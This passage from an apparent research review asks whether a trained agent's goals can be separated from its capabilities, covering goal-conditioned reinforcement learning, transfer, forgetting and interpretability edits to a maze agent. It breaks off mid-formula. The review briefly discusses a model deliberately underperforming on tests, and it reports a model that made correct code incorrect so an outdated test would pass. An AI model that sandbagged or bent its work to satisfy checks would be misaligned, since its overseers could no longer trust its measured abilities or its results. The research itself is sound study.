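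Everitt and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by testing a language model's skills separately on subtasks. They also tried changing its motivation and observed the effect, which gives better evidence than a single score. Gemini 2.0 Flash got better at finding and stacking the tallest blocks when told to "really go for it", and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with encouragement, it did much less well than its measured skills allowed. But the method assumes that a model tries harder on the short subtasks than on the full task. A model that held back equally on both would seem to be doing its best. The scores also measure only how well the model pursues the goal in the prompt, not any goals it acquired in training.

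### Goals, beliefs and unfamiliar environments

Behaviour is ambiguous about beliefs as well as goals. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an optimal agent whose goal the observer knows. In one example, a medical AI has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, whose blood pressure also influences the outcome. Doctors then want to use it on patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two causal models fit all the AI's experience, but they predict different success rates for the two treatments in the new patients: 20% and 80% under one model, 80% and 40% under the other. An observer cannot tell which model the AI has internalised, so they cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

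Past behaviour sometimes rules out an action, and is more likely to do so when the new condition was already common in the original environment. Otherwise, an agent's surprising choice may reflect a mistaken belief rather than an unintended goal. Arghal and colleagues note that behavioural experiments can identify a goal in principle, but only if the experimenter can design new environments and the agent sees everything relevant, maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to those environments. They doubt that agents built from language models meet these conditions.

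Their own maze experiments show the difficulty. When they added a useless key to a maze, GPT-OSS-20B picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves were towards the key. This behaviour is consistent with the model wanting the key to some extent, but also with a habit, learned from text about games, of treating keys as useful.

Reading the model's activations helped with a different ambiguity, whether its inefficient moves came from an inaccurate map of the maze or from not pursuing the goal. Arghal and colleagues reconstructed the maze from the activations and found that, on average, 58% of the moves that were inefficient in the real maze were efficient in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's failures may therefore have come from an inaccurate map. Some moves must have fit the reconstructed maze by luck, since there are only four possible moves and several may be equally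 good. In the densest mazes, which leave less room for lucky matches, the figure was 37%.

### The observer's model

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that tests of a network's internals depend on the observer's assumptions, as behavioural tests do. Someone who trains a probe to detect goals must first decide which examples count as having goals. Different networks may pursue the same goal through different mechanisms, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. A goal may also depend partly on the outside world. For example, a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow may have nothing inside it that stands for cheese.

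Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. To support this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained a separate classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This classifier did no better than chance. But running each network on examples from both tasks might well have shown which one it had learned, in which case the information was in the weights and the classifier failed to extract it. They also looked for a code shared by many networks, while retargeting requires only finding the goal in one network.

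Rajcic and Søgaard are right on the broader point that observers choose which goals to consider and how finely to distinguish them. But these choices do not make every answer arbitrary. "It wants cheese" and "it wants something yellow" lead to different predictions if someone dyes the cheese blue. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

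### Looking inside and intervening

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns policies, so it does not rule out learning more from the mechanism that produces them. They illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, based on his confidence, that he will probably win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Someone who could read her algorithm could distinguish them by checking whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when that chance is above or below one half. But they would need to know what the algorithm's variables stand for, which is hard to establish in a brain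 or a neural network.

Interventions can supply some of that knowledge. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose someone rewires the controls of the agent that always goes left, so that the "left" button moves it right. If the agent wants to be on the left and can learn about the change, it will start pressing the other button, whereas an agent following a simple fixed rule will keep pressing the same one. However, an agent following a longer fixed rule could also switch buttons, if the rule included an instruction for rewired controls. Changing the environment reveals more of the policy, but the theorem applies even to an observer who knows the whole policy.

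Changing the network itself is a different kind of test, because it can show what the planner would do with another reward. A single result would still be ambiguous, since an edit that makes the agent go right may have changed its goal, reversed its planner or overwritten the rule "go left". Testing the agent in many situations helps distinguish these explanations. If one small edit sends an agent to a new exit by efficient routes through thousands of different mazes, the edit is unlikely to have overwritten the moves for each maze separately. Researchers have tried edits of this kind on trained maze agents. Interpreting the results requires evidence from inside the network as well as from its behaviour.

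## What happens when the separation is built in by design?

When designers give an agent its goal as a separate input, nobody has to search the network to find it. Such agents show how many goals one set of weights can support and what training this requires.

### One network for many goals

An ordinary value function V(s) estimates returns under a single reward function. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) added a description of the goal *g* as a second input, giving V(s, g). In their experiments the goal was usually a state to reach. In one version, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers and another turns the goal into a list of the same length. The value estimate is the dot product of the two lists.

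They first trained the network on a random half of the possible goals in a small maze with lava, and it then gave useful values for the other half. In a harder test, they trained it only on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze, and it still produced workable routes to goals in the fourth. It could do this because they described goals and states with the same features, and it had already encountered states in the fourth room. In these tests, they also gave the network the correct values during training, which an agent learning by trial and error does not have.

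Such an agent has a further difficulty. If it earns a reward only when it reaches its goal, and it never gets there, it learns nothing. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, dealt with this by treating failed attempts as successful attempts at something else. The training step goes as follows:

1. Give the agent a goal *g*, let it act, and store each step with the state, the action, the next state and the goal.
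2. On drawing a stored step for training, often replace *g* with a state *g′* that the agent reached later in the same episode.
3. Recalculate the reward as if *g′* had been the goal all along.
4. Update the network by the usual rule for Q-values, with *g′* as an extra input.

Suppose a robot arm tries to push a puck to the left edge of a table, but the puck stops in the middle. The failed attempt can be relabelled as a successful example of pushing the puck to the middle. This is valid because the puck would have moved in the same way whatever the arm was aiming for. One experience can therefore train the network for many goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues used this method to train a simulated arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects, with a reward that recorded only success or failure. Relabelling was crucial to the training, and the trained policies also worked on a physical robot.

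However, relabelling teaches the agent only about goals that it reaches. The chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start (*Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments*, 2024). The goal input also limits which goals people can give the agent. An agent whose goals are single target states cannot accept a mixed goal, such as a point for every coin and a penalty for every gem.

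### Keeping predictions apart from rewards

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to handle mixed goals. Suppose the designers can describe each step by a list of features φ, such as whether the agent took a coin, a gem or a key, and the reward is a weighted sum of those features:

r = φ · w

The weights *w* specify the goal. The value of a policy is then

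Q(s, a) = E[ r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + … ]

= E[ φ₁·w + γ φ₂·w + γ² φ₃·w + … ]

= E[ φ₁ + γ φ₂ + γ² φ₃ + … ] · w

= ψ(s, a) · w

E stands for the average over possible outcomes, and *w* can come outside the sum because it is the same at every step. The entries of ψ are the policy's successor features. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature if the agent takes action *a* and follows the policy from then on. Unlike in an ordinary Q-value, predictions and rewards stay separate until ψ is multiplied by *w*. An agent can learn ψ by the same methods as a Q-value, treating each feature as the reward. When the reward changes, the agent needs only a new *w*, which it can estimate from examples of the new reward.

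The separation is still incomplete, because each ψ describes one particular policy. Multiplying a coin-fetching policy's ψ by a new *w* gives the value of fetching coins under the new goal, but it doesn't produce a better policy. Barreto and colleagues therefore store several policies and have the agent take whichever action has the highest value under any of them:

π(s) = argmax over a of [ max over i of ψᵢ(s, a) · w ]

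Generalised policy improvement produces a policy that provably does at least as well as the best stored policy if the estimated values are exact. If the estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the new policy falls short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

For example, a room might contain a coin, a gem and a key, where each episode ends when the agent takes an item. The discount factor is so close to 1 that delay hardly matters. The agent has stored one policy that fetches the coin, with ψ = (1, 0, 0), and another that fetches the gem, with ψ = (0, 1, 0).

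| Weights w for (coin, gem, key) | Value of coin policy | Value of gem policy | Choice | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 0) | 1 | −1 | Coin | 1 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0) | 0.2 | 0.9 | Gem | 0.9 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | None preferred | 1 |

The agent handles the first two goals correctly without further learning, although one includes a penalty and the other a mixture it has never seen. The third goal is just as easy to state, but neither stored policy reaches the key, so both have a value of 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. A policy that fetched the key would earn 1. The theorem still holds, since 0 matches the value of the best stored policy, but it does not guarantee that the agent will get the key.

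If episodes continued after the first item, the agent could also do better than any stored policy. With *w* = (1, 1, 0), it could fetch the coin, then switch to the gem policy, which would now have the higher value, and fetch the gem as well.

A second theorem limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy for a new goal:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × [ φ_max × (distance from w to the nearest trained w) + ε ]

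Here φ_max is the greatest length of any feature vector, which is 1 in the example. If the two stored policies were trained on (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then (0.2, 0.9, 0) is 0.22 away from the nearest trained goal, and (0, 0, 1) is 1.41 away from both. The guarantee is very loose. Even with γ as low as 0.9 and perfect estimates, it allows losses of about 4.5 on the first new goal and 28 on the second, while the agent in the example loses nothing on the first and at most 1 on the second. Still, it shows that guaranteed performance depends on how accurate the predictions are and how close the new goal is to goals the agent has already trained on.

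In one experiment, an agent moved through four rooms collecting three kinds of objects, whose rewards changed every 20,000 steps over a series of 250 tasks. Its average return was more than double that of an earlier method for reusing old policies, which earned about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another, Barreto and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach four targets, and it also got better at reaching eight others it had never practised. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had built in information about the new goals in advance. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extended the guarantees to rewards that no weighting of the features can match exactly.

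### Taking a new reward without retraining

Successor features require someone to choose the features and the training goals. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) removed both requirements. Its agent explores without any reward and receives a reward function afterwards. This is called zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent does no further learning for the new reward.

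The method starts from the discounted number of visits that a policy can expect to make to each state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and adding up the results gives the policy's value for any reward function. A table of all these visits would be far too large, so two networks, F and B, approximate it:

expected visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

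ρ(s′) is how common that state was in the training data, and *z* is a list of numbers that serves as the goal input. F represents the future of a state and B represents ways of reaching one, so the pair is called a forward-backward representation. Given *z*, the agent takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. To turn a reward function into a goal input, one averages B over the training data, with each state weighted by its reward:

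z = average of r(s′) B(s′)

The policy's value for this reward is F(s, a, z) multiplied by that same average. Since *z* equals the average, the value is F(s, a, z) · z, which the policy maximises. A policy that always takes the best action according to its own value function is optimal, so a perfectly trained agent would have an optimal policy for every reward function, without planning.

During training, the program in effect practises random goals by drawing values of *z* at random and adjusting F and B until their predictions are consistent from one step to the next. In the room with the key, an agent trained this way could learn to fetch the key before anyone offered a reward for it, as long as it reached the key while exploring.

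Compressing every possible reward into one short list of numbers loses information. About 100 numbers were enough for navigation in Touati and Ollivier's experiments, but the agent treats any reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero. Here the agent may have the skill for a goal that its goal input cannot express, unlike in the key example, where the goal was easy to state but the skill was missing.

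Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026), in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, showed that an exact representation needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of state and action, which is infinitely many for a robot with continuous movements. With fewer numbers, the predicted values for some rewards can be arbitrarily wrong. Training is also circular, because the predictions and the policy depend on each other. In a toy world with three states and three actions, the networks had not reached the correct solution after 100,000 updates.

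Zheng and colleagues' version avoids the circularity by learning predictions only for whatever policy produced the training data. Given a new reward, the agent then improves on that policy once. Compared with the original method, the average score rose from 246 to 645 on a benchmark with a simulated four-legged robot and from 271 to 378 on another with a running robot, but fell slightly, from 400 to 379, on a two-legged walker. On tasks that involved moving a cube, the original method scored 2, the new one 3, and the best competitor 30. The simpler method may also miss the best policy for rewards that require several rounds of improvement.

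### Humanoids with a goal input

In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) trained Meta Motivo, a forward-backward agent that controls a simulated human figure with 69 action signals. It learned partly from about 29 hours of recorded human movement. After training, it could accept a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to imitate, all through the same input.

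On 45 test rewards, Meta Motivo achieved on average 61% of the score of agents trained from scratch for each reward. A larger version achieved 72%. Meta Motivo took about 12 seconds to work out its goal input and complete an episode, while a planner with access to the simulator scored 18% higher but needed at least half an hour. The lower scores fit the argument that orthogonality, or flexibility about goals, reduces performance. But part of the gap arose because the specialized agents earned extra reward by moving in ways that no person would. When 50 people compared videos of Meta Motivo and the specialized agents, they judged them about equally successful on the reward tasks and found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases.

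*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to a real humanoid robot. One network made the robot walk, crouch, dance or recover from being pushed over, depending on the goal input. Adding the reward for walking backwards to the reward for raising its arms made the robot do both at once. This resembles an easy version of Abel and Ho's test of combining goals, because legs and arms are separate enough that blending the two old movements might have worked as well.

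The same reward did not always produce the same behaviour, because *z* is calculated from a random sample of stored states. For one of the two rewards that Li and colleagues examined closely, a few of the resulting policies performed very badly. The calculated *z* could also fail to bring out a skill that the network had. With a 4 kg load attached, the robot lost its balance on one leg within 5 seconds. A search over values of *z* then found one that kept it balanced for more than 15 seconds, without changing any weights in the network. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) also recommends adding a step that searches the agent's policies for a better one. An agent that fails at a new goal may therefore have the skill but have received the wrong *z*, though searching for a better one adds work to retargeting.

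These agents also have aims that the goal input does not control. Both teams trained the policy to move like the people in the recordings, whatever reward it was given, and Li and colleagues added penalties for movements that could damage the robot. Changing *z* does not remove these preferences. They are often useful, because a reward for moving forward does not specify how to move, and the preference for human-like movement helps determine that. But even an agent designed with a separate goal input can have other goals encoded in its weights.

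The range of goals is limited too. Meta Motivo receives information only about its own body, so it cannot find its way around a building or handle objects. It also does badly at movements that are rare in the recordings, such as those on the ground. Li and colleagues found that their robot's range and performance also depended on the movements used in training. *OMG* (2026), which describes a system for turning spoken or written commands into robot movements, classes what both models learned as motion primitives close to low-level control. Crouching or keeping one's wrists high is a far more specific goal than tidying a room.

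### Reusing a frozen skill

Another approach is to leave a trained skill as it is and train other networks to use it for a larger task. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, started with a network that could move a single cube to a given position. They froze its weights and trained two further networks around it, using scenes with at most nine cubes. One picks the next cube to move. The other uses that cube's surroundings to scale and shift each input and output of the frozen network. The frozen network always receives a scene that seems to contain only one cube.

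The table gives the share of episodes in which a simulated robot completed a task of building stacks three cubes high.

| Method | 1 cube | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 6 cubes | 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen skill with a fixed rule for choosing cubes | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Frozen skill with learned changes to its goal only | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Further training of the skill itself | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
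| Frozen skill with adjusted inputs and outputs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 |

Changing only the skill's goal input was not enough. A new target position could bring a cube to the top of a stack, but the frozen skill never let go of a cube on its own. Adjusting all the skill's inputs, including its readings of where the robot and the cube were, worked almost as well as adjusting inputs and outputs together, averaging a success rate of 0.81 compared with 0.82, so the skill could produce much of the behaviour that the larger task needed.

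The failure of further training is limited evidence because Mattes and colleagues gave every method the same training budget, and a longer run or a better method might have succeeded. The results also varied between robots. A simulated arm with a gripper completed 75% of stacking episodes with six cubes and 37% with ten. A physical arm placed all five cubes of a two-tower task in 8 out of 10 attempts.

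The larger task was also close to the old one, since arranging thirty cubes means repeatedly moving one cube to one position. The method needs a target position for every object. As with the key, an object that the skill could not handle alone would need its own skill.

### What training had to supply

The designers of all these agents provided a place for the goal and also prepared the agents to handle different goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues relabelled experiences so that the network practised many goals, Barreto and colleagues chose features that the rewards would depend on, and the forward-backward methods draw random goals throughout training. Lintunen (2025), in *VendiRL*, notes that methods for learning skills in advance often rely on what their users already know about later tasks, such as how many skills to learn and which features will matter.

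Networks trained with a goal input show that gradient descent can produce skills that many goals can use. These networks lose some performance and have more to learn in training, and a goal outside the training range may require a skill the agent lacks or a distinction its goal input cannot represent. But they learned to respond to different goals because the goal kept changing while the environment stayed the same. An agent trained on a single reward, like the coin agent, has no goal input and no practice pursuing other goals, so it could score just as well with skills that work for only one goal.

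## Do skills learned under one reward carry over to another?

An agent with no goal input needs further training under a new reward to take on a new goal. How much of its old skill it can reuse depends on what it stored while training under the old reward.

An agent starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, and can step left or right. It earns a reward of 1 for entering square 5, which ends the episode, and the discount is 0.9. A model-free agent that learns Q-values stores one number for each square and direction. If it goes right from square 3, it can get the reward on its second step, so Q(3, right) = 0.9. If it goes left first, it needs at least four steps, so Q(3, left) = 0.9³ = 0.729.

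Now suppose that the reward moves to square 1, and the episode ends there instead.

| Square | Stored value of left | Stored value of right | Correct value of left | Correct value of right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.656 |

Every preference the agent has stored is now for the wrong direction. When the agent reaches square 5 and receives no reward, it lowers only the value of the step it just took. The values for squares 2 and 3 change only on later visits. A model-based agent would recalculate and go left as soon as it learned that the reward had moved.

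Making the model-free agent choose the lower of its two stored values would get it to the new goal, but only because that goal lies in exactly the opposite direction from the old one. If a third arm of the same length led off from the middle, the stored values for entering it and for going left would both be 0.729, so the agent could not use them to choose between the two.

### Telling reuse from relearning

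A deep network may store more than a table does. For example, its early layers might locate walls and its later layers turn that information into values or actions. A new reward changes where the agent should go, but not what a wall looks like, how to get round one, or how to move a limb. The network could keep its skills in perception, obstacle avoidance and control, and relearn the rest.

The simplest test is to train the agent further on the new task, which is called fine-tuning, and compare how many steps it and a new network need to learn the task. Faster learning suggests reuse, although an agent that already moves competently may also learn faster because it collects better experience. Researchers can freeze some layers, so that training changes only the others, and see whether the agent still learns. They can also check whether the final policy keeps its old behavior in situations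 where that behavior would still work.

*Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a modest gain from earlier training. An agent that had learned to reach one goal in a grid took about 6,816 episodes to learn a second, 21% fewer than the 8,620 that an agent needed from scratch. The agent had a separate low-level policy for reaching subgoals, a design that favours reuse.

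Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measured transfer across all 100 ordered pairs of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each agent had an actor, a network that chooses actions, and a critic, a network that estimates Q-values. Their measure was

forward transfer = (average success − average success from scratch) / (1 − average success from scratch)

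The averages cover the whole of training on the second task. A score of 0 means the first task made no difference, and a negative score means it did harm.

| What the agent kept from the first task | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 |
| Old policy, used only to collect the first experience | 0.09 |
| Critic | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.35 |
| Critic, with every layer but the last frozen | −1.29 |

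The critic contributed most, even though it had learned to predict returns under the old reward. Its last layer was reset in these runs. When the agents kept that layer too, the critic's contribution fell to 0.15, and it did harm in 19 pairs instead of 5. This would make sense if the old reward mattered most in the last layer and the earlier layers were more reusable. But the actor transferred better with its old last layer. The agents also received the coordinates of the gripper and objects directly, so the experiment provides little evidence about perception.

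Freezing most of the critic hurt performance in all 100 task pairs, including the ten in which the second task was the same as the first. In those ten, the frozen layers were almost certainly useful, since the agent had just learned the same task with them. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that freezing disrupts training itself, because the actor and critic have to adapt to each other. A failure with frozen layers is therefore weak evidence that a network has nothing to reuse.

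Freezing worked much better in *RAIL* (2026), which describes a method for training encoders, networks that turn observations into an internal description for a policy to use. In three simulated environments, a new policy trained on frozen encoders from one task did almost as well on a second task as a system trained on it from scratch. Ordinary training may produce less reusable descriptions. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) found that the features in standard agents can be so correlated that they are hard for a simple linear learner to use on new tasks. Penalising the correlation during training made the features more useful.

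### When earlier training gets in the way

Earlier training can also prevent an agent from learning a task that would otherwise be easy. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained agents to push an object around a wall with a simulated robot arm. New agents learned this within 3 million steps, but agents that had first learned a sweeping task failed completely. They could still learn, since they did much better on the next task, closing a window. In 780 runs covering 39 pairs of tasks, the harm depended on the tasks, their order and the learning algorithm.

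Resetting the networks before the pushing task solved the problem, but the problem returned when Ahn and colleagues gave the reset network the old network's features as extra input. This is some of the best evidence for the entangled view from these experiments, because features learned for one task seem to have interfered with another.

A network can also learn slowly under a new reward because it has become worse at learning anything. Researchers call this a loss of plasticity, and it can happen even when the reward never changes. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run. After it had collected 100 steps of experience, they updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone, then resumed normal training. The robot had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

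Nikishin and colleagues also trained an agent with nine updates per step, which performed poorly. A new network that started with this agent's stored experience improved quickly and came close to the best possible performance, so the experience was good enough, but the first network could no longer learn from it. They then tried resetting some or all of an agent's layers at intervals while keeping its stored experience. On 26 Atari games, resetting only the last layer raised the average of the middle half of scores from 0.38 to 0.48. For two agents that controlled simulated bodies, resets raised the same measure from 501 to 656 and from 569 to 762. They conjecture that stored experience serves as a model of the world, so a reset erases behaviour and preserves knowledge. If so, behaviour and knowledge were partly separate in these agents, but much of the knowledge was in the stored experience,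 outside the network.

Plasticity loss does not explain every such failure. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (Bordne and Biedenkapp, 2026) found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training, and that unstable value estimates did more damage than plasticity loss in the hardest, noisiest settings. Ahn and colleagues tried four remedies for plasticity loss on the pushing task, and none raised success close to that of a new agent.

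Larger networks keep their plasticity for longer. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained small language models on eight languages in rotation and regularly tested how fast a copy of each model could learn Vietnamese. Models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, excluding embeddings, got worse at learning Vietnamese after the first rotation. A model with 83 million got worse only after the seventh, and the largest, with 314 million, improved by more than 1.5% before declining.

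### Skills that disappear without practice

Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* that plasticity loss, where a network can no longer learn new things, is the opposite failure to forgetting, where it loses old abilities as it learns. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, showed that forgetting can cancel the benefits of earlier training. They gave a simulated robot arm four tasks in sequence: hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a bolt out of a wall, and push an object around a wall. The agent could already do the last two, but it forgot them while practising the first two and ended up learning no faster than an agent trained from scratch.

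When the network was also trained to keep imitating its old behaviour on recorded examples of the last two jobs, it completed all four in 80% of attempts. Evidently it could hold both the old skills and the new ones. In the dungeon game NetHack, an agent that scored about 5,000 points got worse with ordinary fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the old policy raised its score above 10,000.

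Wołczyk and colleagues also checked whether an agent that regained a lost skill had recovered its old solution. In a task that involved pushing an object around a wall, the agent's success fell to zero early in fine-tuning and later returned. But the agent still gave the original policy's actions a lower probability than before, so it had learned a different way to do the task, which its final success rate alone would not have shown.

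In the robot experiment, the goals of the last two jobs never changed, yet the agent still forgot how to do them. So when an agent loses a skill after its reward changes, it may have stopped practising the skill, and the loss does not show that the skill depended on the old goal.

### From office work to software

Training on office work can improve a language model's performance in software engineering. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks involving things like spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering. The model learned first from 3,000 successful runs by another model, Kimi K2.6, and then through reinforcement learning, where its reward was the share of a task's requirements it met. Its success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of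 fixing problems in real software, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%.

It solved 77 problems that the original model had failed. The net gain was only about 42 out of 731, so it must also have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

Training changed how the model worked in both fields. When planning a student's courses, the original model wrote that every course had to be at second-year level, then broke that rule while fixing an overloaded semester. In a programming task, it wrote correct code, then made it incorrect to satisfy an outdated test. The trained model followed the requirements in both cases. It also ran formal tests in 73.3% of its programming attempts, up from 37.5%, and the share of retrieved information that it had already seen fell from 22.5% to 14.3%.

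These are better described as work habits shared across tasks than as a new general skill. Office work is very unlikely to have taught the model how a particular piece of software was built, so most of the programming knowledge it used must have come from earlier training. Ritchie and colleagues favour a similar explanation, but they trained only one model, once, and did not test which features of the tasks mattered. Greater persistence or better use of tools could explain some of the gain, and the model may have copied some of its habits from Kimi K2.6.

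The study gives some support to the view that goals and capabilities are separable, because habits learned in one kind of work were useful in another. But the subject matter changed much more than the goal did. In both fields, the goal was to meet requirements that someone else had set, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen under a very different reward.

### Changing what an outcome is worth

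In most of these experiments, the agents practised the new task before researchers judged them. The devaluation test that psychologists use on animals is stricter, because it looks for a change in behaviour before any practice. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, explain that the method was to pair sugar pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill.

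Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others. If food had come, they could have learned from scratch that pressing now brought something unpleasant. Without it, they had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Pressing less is therefore a sign of a goal-directed choice, while a rat that presses as much as the control group is acting out of habit, like the corridor agent.

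Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. After the sugar water was paired with illness once, the rats performed the second action less than the control group did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats cut back on the first action if they had tasted the sugar water again after the illness. An action that looks habitual may therefore sometimes persist because the animal has not yet learned how bad the outcome has become.

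An animal that reduces an action after devaluation may be planning step by step, or it may be using successor features, which would also allow it to adjust because they keep predictions separate from rewards. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes an experiment designed to distinguish these possibilities in people. Participants learned two three-picture sequences, one of which led to a larger reward. The experimenters then swapped either the rewards or the links between the middle and final pictures, and showed participants only those pictures. Either swap reversed which starting picture was better, and participants then said which one they preferred.

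| What the person stores | Preference after swapping rewards | Preference after swapping links |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each picture | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Long-run predictions of which pictures follow | Reversed | Unchanged |
| A model of each single step | Reversed | Reversed |

The 58 participants changed their preferences after both swaps but changed them more after the reward swap, which suggests that they combined long-run predictions with step-by-step planning. In a second experiment, a large new reward appeared on a branch that participants had learned not to take. Only the rewards had changed, but fewer people switched their first choice than after an ordinary reward swap. Long-run predictions fail here because they describe where the old policy leads.

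Researchers would have to adapt these tests for neural networks. A model-free agent with fixed weights cannot learn that a reward has changed, so the tests would always classify its behavior as habitual. A fairer test would copy the experiment with pictures: train the agent under the new reward only in rooms close to the outcome, then start it in distant rooms it has not revisited. If it still heads for the old outcome, its choices there are habits. If it changes course to suit the new reward, they may depend on something in the network that represents the outcome's value. But training in one room alters weights that the agent uses in every room, so researchers would need to examine the network's internals to be sure.

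## Can the goal inside a trained agent be found and changed?

One way to test whether an agent's goal is separable from its capabilities is to find what determines the trained agent's target, change only that, and see whether the agent pursues something else as skillfully as before. This is a more direct test than further training, which can change any weight in the network and so does not show which part held the goal. The first detailed attempt at this direct test used an agent that walks through mazes looking for cheese.

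### A mouse with more than one goal

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of 15 maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network is model-free and has 3.5 million parameters. At each step it receives an image of the whole maze and either moves in one of four directions or stays put. In training it earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner.

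When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it, sometimes headed for the top-right corner, and in a few mazes did neither. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,200 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer to the corner, fewer steps from the fork, or closer to the fork in a straight line.

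The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because the walls determine how far the agent must walk to reach its reward. The effect suggests that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it, as shard theory would predict. (Alex Turner, who co-developed shard theory, supervised the project.) But among 13 of the networks, each trained with the cheese in a corner region of a different size, the effect appeared in nine, was absent in three and was reversed in one.

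### Editing the agent's map

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that works like a coarse map of the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 whose values were high wherever the cheese was.

They then overwrote these 11 channels with values recorded in another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should make no difference, and values from a maze with cheese elsewhere should redirect the agent. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese locations differed and in 11% when they matched. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

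A second measure gave weaker results. Averaged over all the squares of 30 mazes, swaps changed the agent's action probabilities by 0.88% when the other maze had its cheese in the same place and by 1.26% when the other maze was chosen at random. For 11 other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. An average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones, but if the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% figure should have been close to zero.

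Mini and colleagues also tried writing a target into the map by hand. They picked a square, found the matching position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, and set that activation to +5.5 every time the agent chose a move. The agent often walked to the chosen square and ignored the real cheese, but in other mazes the edit didn't redirect it.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated

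path probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

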